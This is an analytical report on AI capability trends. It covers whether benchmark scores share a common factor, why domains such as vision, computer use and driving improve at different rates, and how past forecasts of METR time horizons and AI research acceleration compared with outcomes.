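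A common factor can also appear to weaken because the models have become more similar in general ability. Suppose that general ability varies between models with a standard deviation of 2, and each benchmark adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between two benchmarks is then 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If weaker models drop out and the standard deviation of general ability falls to 1, the correlation falls to 0.5, although the domains are no more separate than before.

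Krakauer also reports trade-offs. Once he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. But when all the weights are nearly equal, removing the first component amounts to subtracting each model's average score, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. With five benchmarks, that forces the average correlation to be close to −1/4, whether or not improving at one thing makes a model worse at another.

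After this step, the correlation was still 0.59 between competition mathematics and doctoral-level science and 0.53 between school arithmetic and simple programming, but it was −0.80 between school arithmetic and doctoral-level science. These differences suggest that hard reasoning and routine problem-solving are partly separate, even though both improve with general ability.

### Signs of more than one dimension

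*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme models. In one, every benchmark measures a separate ability, and the abilities are uncorrelated. In the other, a single general ability accounts for everything except noise. Benchmark scores are correlated among AI systems of the same date, which is hard to reconcile with complete independence, but there are several reasons to doubt that one ability is enough.

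The errors of single-number capability indices vary by company, so they are not pure noise. Ho and colleagues predicted each benchmark score from a model's overall capability. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variance. But Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on *SWE-bench Verified*, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on *GeoBench*, which involves interpreting images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on *GeoBench*.

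These differences show that a developer can improve in one domain without improving equally in another. The best scores across all companies can still rise together in both domains, for instance if Anthropic concentrates on coding and Google on images.

The four-axis version of the capability index is another sign of separate trends. It rates each model on four abilities instead of one, and it predicts held-out scores much better than the single-axis version. Part of that advantage may come from the human groups in the data, because people find visual puzzles easy and doctoral-level science hard, while many models show the opposite pattern.

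The four axes are less certain. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. One axis consists mostly of older question-answering tests, and no one had tested a model released after mid-2024 on the benchmarks that define it best. This axis may therefore reflect the period when those tests were used as much as it reflects a skill.

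The number of dimensions also depends on the statistical method. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) finds more distinct skills, eight according to Zhu, in data on 60 models and 44 benchmarks. In Kearns's raw scores, the largest factor accounts for 72 per cent of the shared variance. When he rescaled the same scores with a logistic curve, the largest factor accounted for 41 per cent and the next for 37. In Zhu's data, a similar rescaling instead raised the largest factor's share, to 92 per cent.

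The ADeLe Team, a group that develops AI evaluations, objects to identifying abilities from differences between models. Factor analysis can't find an ability that every model has or every model lacks, because the models don't differ on it. If a hundred language models all score zero on a test of folding laundry, the test has no effect on the factors, yet laundry may be the domain that lags furthest behind. The factors will also change as new models replace old ones, and they depend on which benchmarks are in the data.

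Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* instead starts from 18 abilities that its designers chose in advance, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. It covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, with each question rated for how much of every ability it demands. Comparing these demands with a model's ability profile predicts whether the model will succeed. The predictions were tested for 15 models on kinds of task that had not been used to fit them. When a question the model got right was paired with one it got wrong, the one it got right had the higher predicted chance of success in 73 to 85 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

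This is good evidence that a detailed profile helps to predict which questions a model can answer, but it is not evidence that the 18 abilities have separate trends. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which introduced the method, checked for overlap between abilities by correlating the demands of the questions. Two abilities that are distinct by this test could still improve together.

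Under the equation, models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still have jagged performance, though the ADeLe Team also argues that these two claims are inconsistent. A model can be far better at mathematics than at computer use because a(j) differs between the two domains, while a single g drives all the improvement in both.

### Shared models, chips and budgets

Mathematics, software and computer use are less independent of one another than most technologies in the cost data. The same AI model now often handles all three, they depend on the same chips, and the same few companies pay for the training.

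This makes a shared trend plausible before looking at any correlations. How much independent evidence the AI curves contain depends on how closely their shocks are correlated. If the shocks to n domains all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as the average of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent domains. With ten domains and a correlation of 0.7, that is 1.4 independent domains. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 3.6. No one has measured ρ for AI domains over time, so these figures are only illustrations. But if it is high, ten successful forecasts in ten domains are little more impressive than one, and a cut in spending could make all ten forecasts wrong together.

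Whether the domains would also keep moving together after such a cut depends on why they moved together before it. Epoch AI distinguishes two possible explanations, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each domain needs separate work, but developers fund all of it at once because customers want models that can do everything.

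The two worlds differ when developers change their priorities. Suppose a company with less money keeps training its models on software but stops paying for new mathematics data. In the deep world, mathematics continues to benefit from the work on software. In the contingent world, mathematics stalls, and a gap opens that no one could have predicted from the earlier correlations. In the equation, the deep world has a real g that no one can direct at one domain, while g in the contingent world largely reflects developers' decisions to fund every domain.

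Epoch AI takes Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world. Companies' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, because they would have less reason to buy it if general ability were enough for every domain. But that spending would also make sense if training in one domain improved performance in others. The answer is probably in between, with enough carry-over to keep related domains close and enough dependence on specialised work that they could separate if companies shifted their spending.

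A shared trend is the better starting assumption for mathematics, science questions and software. Their measured rates of progress are close enough that the true rates could be equal, though measurement error means they could also differ moderately. Computer use probably follows the same trend, but its rate is less certain.

Driving is a much weaker candidate for sharing a trend with the other domains. It needs its own sensors and data from the road, and it has to meet safety requirements that a mathematics test does not. None of these benchmark studies measures it. The slow progress of Tesla's system could mean that driving responds weakly to the common trend or that it follows a separate one. If language models suddenly improve faster, driving progress would speed up in proportion in the first case and continue at the same rate in the second. Until driving has a record long enough to include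 such a change, its own past is a safer basis for a forecast than progress in mathematics.

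## Why do some domains improve faster, and do the slow ones catch up?

A technology tends to improve faster if engineers can change its parts one at a time. Making the parts smaller also helps, as does progress in related technologies. The usual explanation for AI's uneven progress is that developers can train models most effectively on tasks where a computer can check the answers. Poor vision, missing context and slow physical trials also hold back progress in some domains. AI improved quickly in several of its weak areas in 2026, though it is less clear that its abilities are becoming more even overall.

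### How a design limits its own improvement

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, a preprint of a 2011 article, offer a simple model of why some costs fall faster than others. A technology has several parts, each with its own cost, and changing one part can alter the cost of others. A new battery, for instance, may need a different casing. Engineers improve the design by trial and error:

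1. Pick a part at random.
2. Draw new random costs for that part and every part that depends on it.
3. Keep the change if those parts now cost less in total. Otherwise, go back to the old version.

Parts that depend on each other are hard to improve because changing one also changes the costs of others, and the total has to fall. Suppose each part now costs 0.1, and a change gives every part it affects a new cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A change that affects only one part lowers its cost one time in ten. A change that affects two parts lowers their total cost one time in 50, and one that affects three does so about one time in 220.

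Success also becomes rarer as costs fall. With a single part, the average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t), so it takes nine attempts to reach a tenth of the original cost and 99 to reach a hundredth. For a whole technology, the long-run pattern has the same form as Wright's law, with attempts in place of production:

cost ∝ attempts^(−α), where α = 1/(γ · d*)

Here γ measures how hard it is to improve individual parts, and equals 1 in the example above. The design complexity, d*, measures how entangled the slowest-improving part is. Of the changes that affect a given part's cost, the least entangled is the one that affects the fewest parts, and d* is the largest such number across all parts.

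For example, take a device with three parts:

| Part | What changing it affects | Smallest change that affects this part |
|---|---|---|
| Casing | Casing | 1 part |
| Battery | Battery and casing | 2 parts |
| Circuit | Circuit, battery and casing | 3 parts |

The circuit limits the long-run rate, so d* is 3. With γ at 1, α is 1/3, and each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by 21 per cent. This is close to the drop often reported for solar modules with each doubling of production. Making the battery independent of the casing would not change the rate. But if engineers could change the circuit without affecting the casing, d* would fall to 2 and each doubling of attempts would cut the cost by 29 per cent.

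The model may also explain why some technologies improve steadily and others in jumps. If many parts are equally slow to improve, the variations in their progress average out. If one part is much slower than the rest, it eventually makes up most of the cost, and the total barely changes until a rare improvement to that part.

If the number of attempts grows exponentially at rate g, the yearly improvement rate is g/(γ · d*). With attempts growing at 0.30 a year, the device improves at 0.10 a year, or 0.15 with the simpler circuit. Differences in improvement rates between technologies could therefore come from how fast effort grows as well as from their designs.

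McNerney and colleagues proposed testing the model by comparing engineers' maps of how parts affect one another with the technologies' cost records, but they had not done so. The test would be difficult because γ is hard to measure separately, and a map of whole systems gives a different complexity from a map of individual components. Real engineers also use what they know instead of searching at random, and they can redesign how the parts fit together.

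### Smaller parts and borrowed progress

Some technologies improve because their parts can shrink. Halving a transistor's length and width makes room for four where there was one. If length and width each shrink at 0.15 a year, the number of transistors that fit on a chip grows at 0.30. A passenger seat can't shrink this way, because it still has to fit a person. This difference helps explain why all four computer hardware series are among the five fastest in Farmer and Lafond's data. Funk and Magee name smaller features, new materials and new processes as three ways technologies improve before anyone sells them.

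A technology can also benefit from progress in other fields. *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (Pichler, Lafond and Farmer, 2020) used links between technologies to predict how fast each field would innovate, as measured by patents. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) states that innovation in neighbouring fields may be as important as a field's own efforts, though it is uncertain how a change in one sector spreads to others.

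Sometimes progress has to wait for other inventions. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes simulations by Arthur and Polak in which logic circuits evolved from simpler ones. The most complex designs appeared only after designs of intermediate complexity. The paper also argues that models like the one by McNerney and colleagues leave out the exchange between science and technology.

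Mathematics, software and computer use all draw on the same progress in chips, so hardware progress is a poor explanation for why they improve at different rates. It may matter more for robots and cars, which also need sensors, motors and batteries. According to Roodman and Bye's figures, lithium batteries have improved only about a third as fast as computing.

### Answers that a computer can check

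In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a 2025 talk, that developers can make a model very good at a task if they have a reliable reward signal for it. Mathematics and programming provide such signals, since a computer can check a numerical answer or run a program. By contrast, a business strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and arranging several children's summer camps has no obvious score, although it is not intellectually difficult.

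Games are easy to score, and progress in them can be very fast. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its base difficulty.

Work that needs human judgement looks harder. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average.

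*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that newer models did not meet Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task either. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. It is hard to write a program that would reward a model for having new ideas, improving on its first attempts or picking out the key findings.

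But models can also fail at work that is easy to check. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own research agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs and 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Developers can usually test such code automatically, so a missing reward signal is unlikely to explain most of these failures.

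Companies' priorities probably matter too. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had a record score in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points on Epoch AI's software index. Both fields have plenty of checkable problems, so checkability alone can't explain the difference.

### Visual perception

The best evidence on vision comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four similar tasks, and each model attempted every question six times. The main score is the chance that a model answers each of the four questions in a family correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in a row.

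This is much stricter than an ordinary score. A model that got 98 per cent of attempts right, with errors scattered at random, would get all 16 right only 72 per cent of the time. The best five of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts correctly and averaged 86 per cent on the stricter score. That average is higher than random errors would produce because their mistakes were concentrated in a few questions.

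Errors in visual perception made up 73 per cent of wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. An AI judge classified the errors, and when a second AI judge did the same, the share was 72 per cent. These figures depend on the choice of questions. Images appear in 58 per cent of the questions, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

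Comparing the models with people gives stronger evidence that the models' vision is unusually weak. People answered 84 per cent of visual questions correctly and 76 per cent of mathematical and algorithmic ones, while the models scored 83 and 98 per cent. The human figures include questions that Kelly and colleagues later removed, so the order of the categories is more informative than the exact scores.

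All the questions have short answers or clear grading rules, so difficulty in checking answers doesn't explain why vision lags. Extra reasoning also helps vision very little. Raising Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort increased its stricter score by 42 percentage points in mathematics and algorithms but only 3 in vision. A method that greatly improves one domain can therefore do little for another, even within the same model.

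### Training data, context and physical work

The amount of training data probably matters, but its effect is hard to separate from that of checkable answers, since mathematics and programming have plenty of both. Kelly and colleagues found that in 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise without accounting for what had changed. This is a small piece of evidence that the amount of data matters, because such errors would be expected if the familiar version appeared far more often in the training data.

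Toner attributes AI's slower progress in much office work to missing context. A developer can give a model an entire code base as text. But Toner describes a colleague who manages research finances through several awkward university websites, where some of the guidance is out of date, and who has to know whom to ask for an exception. Little of that knowledge exists in a form that anyone could paste into a model. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, written when GPT-5.2 was new, identifies memory as a related weakness that had improved very little.

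Models are getting better at using the websites, which is a separate skill from knowing whom to ask. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on *OSWorld 2.0*, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. Computer use was roughly two years behind mathematics and software in METR's 2025 data, but we can't tell from that lag how much came from trouble operating the interface and how much from missing context.

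Toner also points to adversaries. A scientist who uses AI for research wants it to succeed, whereas AI on a public website or in a military system has to withstand people trying to make it fail. The same model may therefore be good enough for one setting long before it is safe in another.

Trials take longer in physical work. A computer can run thousands of short programs while a car completes one drive, and a failed drive can injure someone. In McNerney and colleagues' model, progress depends on the number of attempts, so slower attempts mean slower progress even if the task is no harder. This could help explain why Tesla's self-driving system improved at about a fifth of the typical rate for the faster domains.

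Physical and mental work are also hard to separate. Toner notes that machines can already make and measure some new materials automatically, because the samples are powders or liquids that are easy to handle. Other laboratory work involves building a part, finding that it doesn't quite work and building another. An experienced scientist can advise on this over a video call, but that advice draws on decades of hands-on work. Toner doubts that an AI without such experience would give good advice.

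### Weak spots that have closed

People who expect AI's abilities to even out argue that a weakness attracts effort once it becomes the main obstacle to using AI. Some also expect AI to take over AI research and fix its own remaining weaknesses. Toner describes this view and the related idea of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could do everything a person does remotely.

The Remote Labor Index is the strongest recent evidence for this side. It measures how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

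The odds of success rose about 27-fold in just over a year. With the average slope that METR used for benchmarks without detailed results, this equals between five and six doublings of the time horizon, or about one every two months. If the true slope were twice as steep, the doubling time would be over four months, which is still within METR's range for mathematics, science questions and software. People judge the finished projects, so the increase shows that AI can improve quickly at work that a computer can't easily grade. But each project comes with a written brief, so the index is weaker evidence about jobs that depend on unwritten context.

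Vision has also improved quickly. The table gives Kelly and colleagues' stricter scores for two pairs of successive models. The last column is the odds of success in mathematics and algorithms divided by the odds in vision.

| Model | Mathematics and algorithms | Vision | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 73.9% | 18.6 | 4.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% | 8.1 | 6.3 |
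| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 30.5% | 40.3 | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 62.4% | 20.9 | 3.0 |

For Claude, vision caught up in both percentage points and odds. For OpenAI's models, the gap more than halved in percentage points but grew in odds, because the failure rate in mathematics fell proportionally faster. The growth in odds is very uncertain, because there are only 40 families of mathematical and algorithmic questions and a failure rate of 1.7 per cent amounts to less than one family. Still, a domain can appear to catch up on one scale while falling further behind on another.

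All four models came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting the questions, so these gains are not just a result of choosing questions that older models had failed.

### Reasons the unevenness may last

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Toner makes the more limited claim that AI may keep improving while staying bad at some important things. This is compatible with AI eventually surpassing people at most tasks, and with great disruption before then. Toner is interested in which abilities arrive first and how long the others take.

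A low score at one date can't show that a gap is growing, though people often cite results like the models' failure to meet Epoch AI's employee standard for this view. The change between the two rounds is more informative, but it gives mixed evidence. In October, the best Claude and OpenAI models both averaged 65 per cent. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent, while GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65. If the rounds are comparable, Claude models improved greatly at this work in a few weeks and OpenAI's did not, even though the two new models roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index.

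There is some evidence that the gap between AI agents' reliability and their accuracy is growing. Kelly and colleagues cite Rabanser and colleagues (2026), who found that agents' consistency from one run to the next had improved more slowly than their average accuracy. The gap matters most for jobs in which a single mistake has serious consequences.

The expectation that AI research will remove every weakness also assumes that AI will be good at research. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the research tasks lasting two to four hours. In METR's November update, staff judged that none of the AI evaluations designed by models were useful. If choosing good research questions is one of the slow domains, automating the rest of AI research would speed up progress but would not remove that obstacle.

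Moving effort to a weak spot may also help less than it seems. In the three-part device, random search devotes a third of all attempts to the circuit, the slowest part to improve. Moving almost all attempts there would at most triple that number, which would lower the long-run cost by about 31 per cent. After that, each doubling of attempts would still cut the cost by 21 per cent. A lasting change in the rate would require a simpler design or effort that keeps growing faster. The same distinction between a single gain and a faster rate may apply to AI, although AI training is not assembled from parts like a battery and a circuit. Hiring more people to work on vision could produce a single gain, whereas a method that made reasoning as useful for images as it is for mathematics could change the rate.

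Some of the apparent persistence comes from how people look for weaknesses. Toner described in a talk models that answered about half of a set of doctoral-level science questions but could not reliably tell whether two lines crossed once or twice. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), Mollick thought the remaining gaps were no longer about simple errors. Kelly and colleagues did find simple errors, but they had to search for questions that produced them. If researchers replace each solved test with a new collection of failures, AI will look uneven every year, even if the gaps are shrinking.

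Vision and computer use are therefore good candidates to catch up, because developers can generate checkable tasks for both and recent models have improved at them. Open-ended work may be another, judging by the Remote Labor Index. The case is much weaker for work that depends on unwritten context, which these tests hardly measure. It is also much weaker for physical work, where the only measured rate of progress, Tesla's, was far too slow to catch up.

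## Have AI trends been steady, and how have forecasts of them fared?

AI progress in mathematics and software sped up around 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Forecasts for these domains have more often been too low than too high, but too few independent tests exist to show that AI forecasts in general tend to be too low. Most other domains have hardly any forecasts to score.

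### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines whether the pace of progress has changed on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on *WeirdML V2*, in which models write machine-learning code.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, which means constant progress. Another allowed a single break, and a third used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. The remaining five could bend upwards, and the steepest reaches infinity at a finite date.

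They then compared the curves using hindcasts, adding one observation to the data each time. They had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models did best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Grace found the same combination of a jump and a change of rate in many older technologies.

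The size and shape of the acceleration are less certain. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well as the separate lines, but they imply that progress will keep speeding up, while the separate lines imply that it will continue at a constant, faster rate. The separate lines also benefit from hindsight, because nobody could have drawn a trend line for reasoning models before OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Companies also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time, so the label "reasoning" covers several changes.

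*WeirdML V2* showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. It also tests programming, so the speed-up was not equal across all kinds of software tasks. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, which are unusual conditions that recent training has not focused on. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a break in the trend.

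The three measures that accelerated rely mainly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The test therefore can't show whether progress also accelerated in driving, office work or other tasks that are hard to check.

### METR's doubling times

METR introduced time horizons in March 2025 and found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it recalculated the trend with its enlarged task suite.

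| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Improvement rate, enlarged suite (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 1.3 |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 1.9 |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 2.9 |

The new tasks made recent growth look faster because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. But the doubling time shortens with either set of tasks. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin dates the change to mid-2024.

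The faster pace seems to have held since then. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months in METR's November update. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The trend looks more like a single change of rate around 2024 than a continuing acceleration.

### Has Anthropic sped up again?

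METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. For the assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

The main public evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster is the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the measured speed-up at 1.9-fold, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models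 lowered the estimate to 1.4.

Part of the measured speed-up could be the earlier one caused by reasoning models. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, in the middle of METR's baseline period. Suppose Anthropic's models improved at a pace of 1 before that date and 2.5 afterwards, in line with Epoch AI's finding. The average over the baseline period would be about 1.6. Simply continuing at 2.5 would then look like a 1.6-fold acceleration, even though nothing had changed since February 2025. (The one-off jump that came with reasoning models would raise the baseline average and make this effect smaller.)

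The time horizons of publicly released models have not begun to grow twice as fast. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 5.3 hours on METR's enlarged suite. About ten months later, GPT-6 Astra's was one working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon grew 7.5 times, or doubled every 3.4 months. The trend for models from 2024 onwards was already slightly faster than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos, with no other change of rate, could explain the public models alone, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

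METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR may therefore have better evidence than it could publish, but outsiders can't easily judge its tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

If that view is right, it matters for how long the faster pace can last. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much help a doubling would require. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

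Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing power for training. Suppose these contribute 0.6 and 0.4 to a total pace of 1. To double the total without faster growth in computing power, algorithms must contribute 1.6, or 2.7 times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because the easier discoveries come first, AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now has to multiply researchers' labour by about ten.

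Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. Such self-reports are weak evidence, but the calculation shows why a forecaster should not simply extend the doubled rate. Progress will accelerate further if AI's help grows quickly enough, and will slow down if that help stops growing.

### A prediction of slowing

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a slowdown fitted METR's data at least as well as continued exponential growth did. They fitted a logistic S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025.

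They also proposed a model in which a time horizon is the product of a base-model part and a reasoning part, each following its own S-curve. The base models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. This forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

In the second model, growth from a series of techniques can look like one exponential. Scaling up models produced rapid growth that then faded, and reasoning took over. If no new technique arrives after reasoning, growth stops.

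The single S-curve fitted much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But the comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, which gives the longest horizons the most weight. Missing a 170-minute horizon by 10 per cent adds 289 to the squared error, while missing a 4-minute horizon by half adds 4. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, which avoids this problem. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

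METR also objected that, before growth has visibly slowed, small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The same objection applies to forecasts of technology adoption.

Later results ruled out the single S-curve. Its inflection point is halfway to its ceiling, and the best models around that point had horizons of roughly 100 minutes, so the ceiling was a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its 95 per cent interval was above the ceiling.

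There has been less time to test the two-part model, because its plateau was due to begin only this summer, but its forecast was already too low before then. Extending METR's old trend from the last model in Ge and colleagues' data gives about six and a half hours for early July 2026, and the two-part model's forecast was similar. Opus 4.6 had passed that level in February, so both forecasts were too low. The two-part model's forecast, which included a slowdown, has since fallen further behind.

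Ge and colleagues presented their curves as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast. They are still right that past growth depended on new techniques, and that a trend line can't guarantee more of them.

### Early benchmark forecasts

The best-known early test began in August 2021, when the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt published professional forecasters' predictions of the best scores on four benchmarks by June 2022. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent on *MATH*, a set of competition problems, and the actual score was 50 per cent. They expected 57 per cent on *MMLU*, a broad multiple-choice test, and the actual score was about 68 per cent. The score for recognising actions in videos was close to the forecast. The score for recognising images altered to fool the model was about 67 per cent, slightly below the forecast of 70 per cent.

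In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experienced forecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it an 8.6 per cent chance. Models from two companies reached that standard in July 2025.

The largest errors in both exercises were in mathematics. The 2021 forecasts also underestimated progress in one domain while overestimating it in another at the same date.

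### Trend forecasts for 2026

To test several simple trends against GPT-6 Astra's time horizon, the table extends each one ten months from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours. The fourth row uses the capability trend that Ho and colleagues estimated in late 2025. By their conversion, it multiplies time horizons by 7.6 each year.

| Trend | Forecast horizon | Actual horizon (about 40 hours) divided by forecast | Forecast date for 40 hours |
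|---|---|---|---|
| METR, models from 2019 | 16 hours | 2.6 | 9 months too late |
| METR, models from 2023 | 27 hours | 1.5 | 2 to 3 months too late |
| METR, models from 2024 | 58 hours | 0.7 | 1 to 2 months too early |
| Ho and colleagues | 29 hours | 1.4 | 2 months too late |

The trend fitted to the longest record gave the worst forecast. This is the opposite of Farmer and Lafond's result for older technologies, but one would expect it after a large change in rate. The other three trends did about equally well, given the uncertainty in time horizon estimates. METR also changed its tasks again before the November update, which could account for errors of this size.

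Ho and colleagues' trend also did well on their own scale. They scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the same models score 130 and 150 on Epoch AI's published index, so their trend of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year on that index. Extending the trend from GPT-5's release in August 2025 gives 164 for September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166.

### Forecasts by people

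Some forecasts overestimated progress in software. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that the best score on the coding benchmark *SWE-bench* would reach 85 per cent by the end of August. Comments on tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, put the actual score at 75 per cent, up from about 64 when the scenario came out. The gain was about half the size predicted.

The scenario also put the 80 per cent time horizon at about four hours by the end of 2025. The leading model at that time, GPT-5.2, had a 50 per cent horizon of about six hours, judging by figures from Understanding AI. If that was five times its 80 per cent horizon, as is usual, the 80 per cent horizon was a little over one hour, and the forecast was too high by a factor of about three.

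In January 2026, Cotra forecast what the longest 50 per cent time horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than 15 and a 20 per cent chance of more than 40. A horizon of about 40 hours is 1.7 times the median and at the top of that range. After Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours, which looks too high with a few weeks of the year left.

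Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research were too low, if METR's assessment is right. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derive a factor of 1.7 from METR's figures, which they say is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. By that estimate, *AI 2027* underestimated research acceleration in 2026, although it had overestimated progress on coding benchmarks in 2025. This comparison depends on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration, so it is much less certain than a benchmark score.

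Forecasts based on clean software tasks seem to overestimate what AI can do in messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80 per cent horizons extrapolated from METR's data and Epoch AI's index with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those for real work at the two companies.

That gap is slightly more than five doublings, or about a year and a half at the current pace. If the gap is constant, a forecaster can subtract it. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did, which would mean that the horizon for real work is growing at a lower rate. Four months is a short period, though, and the companies may define tasks and success differently from METR.

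No comparable forecasts exist for work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reported that models in METR's November update were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single result can't show whether progress was faster or slower than expected.

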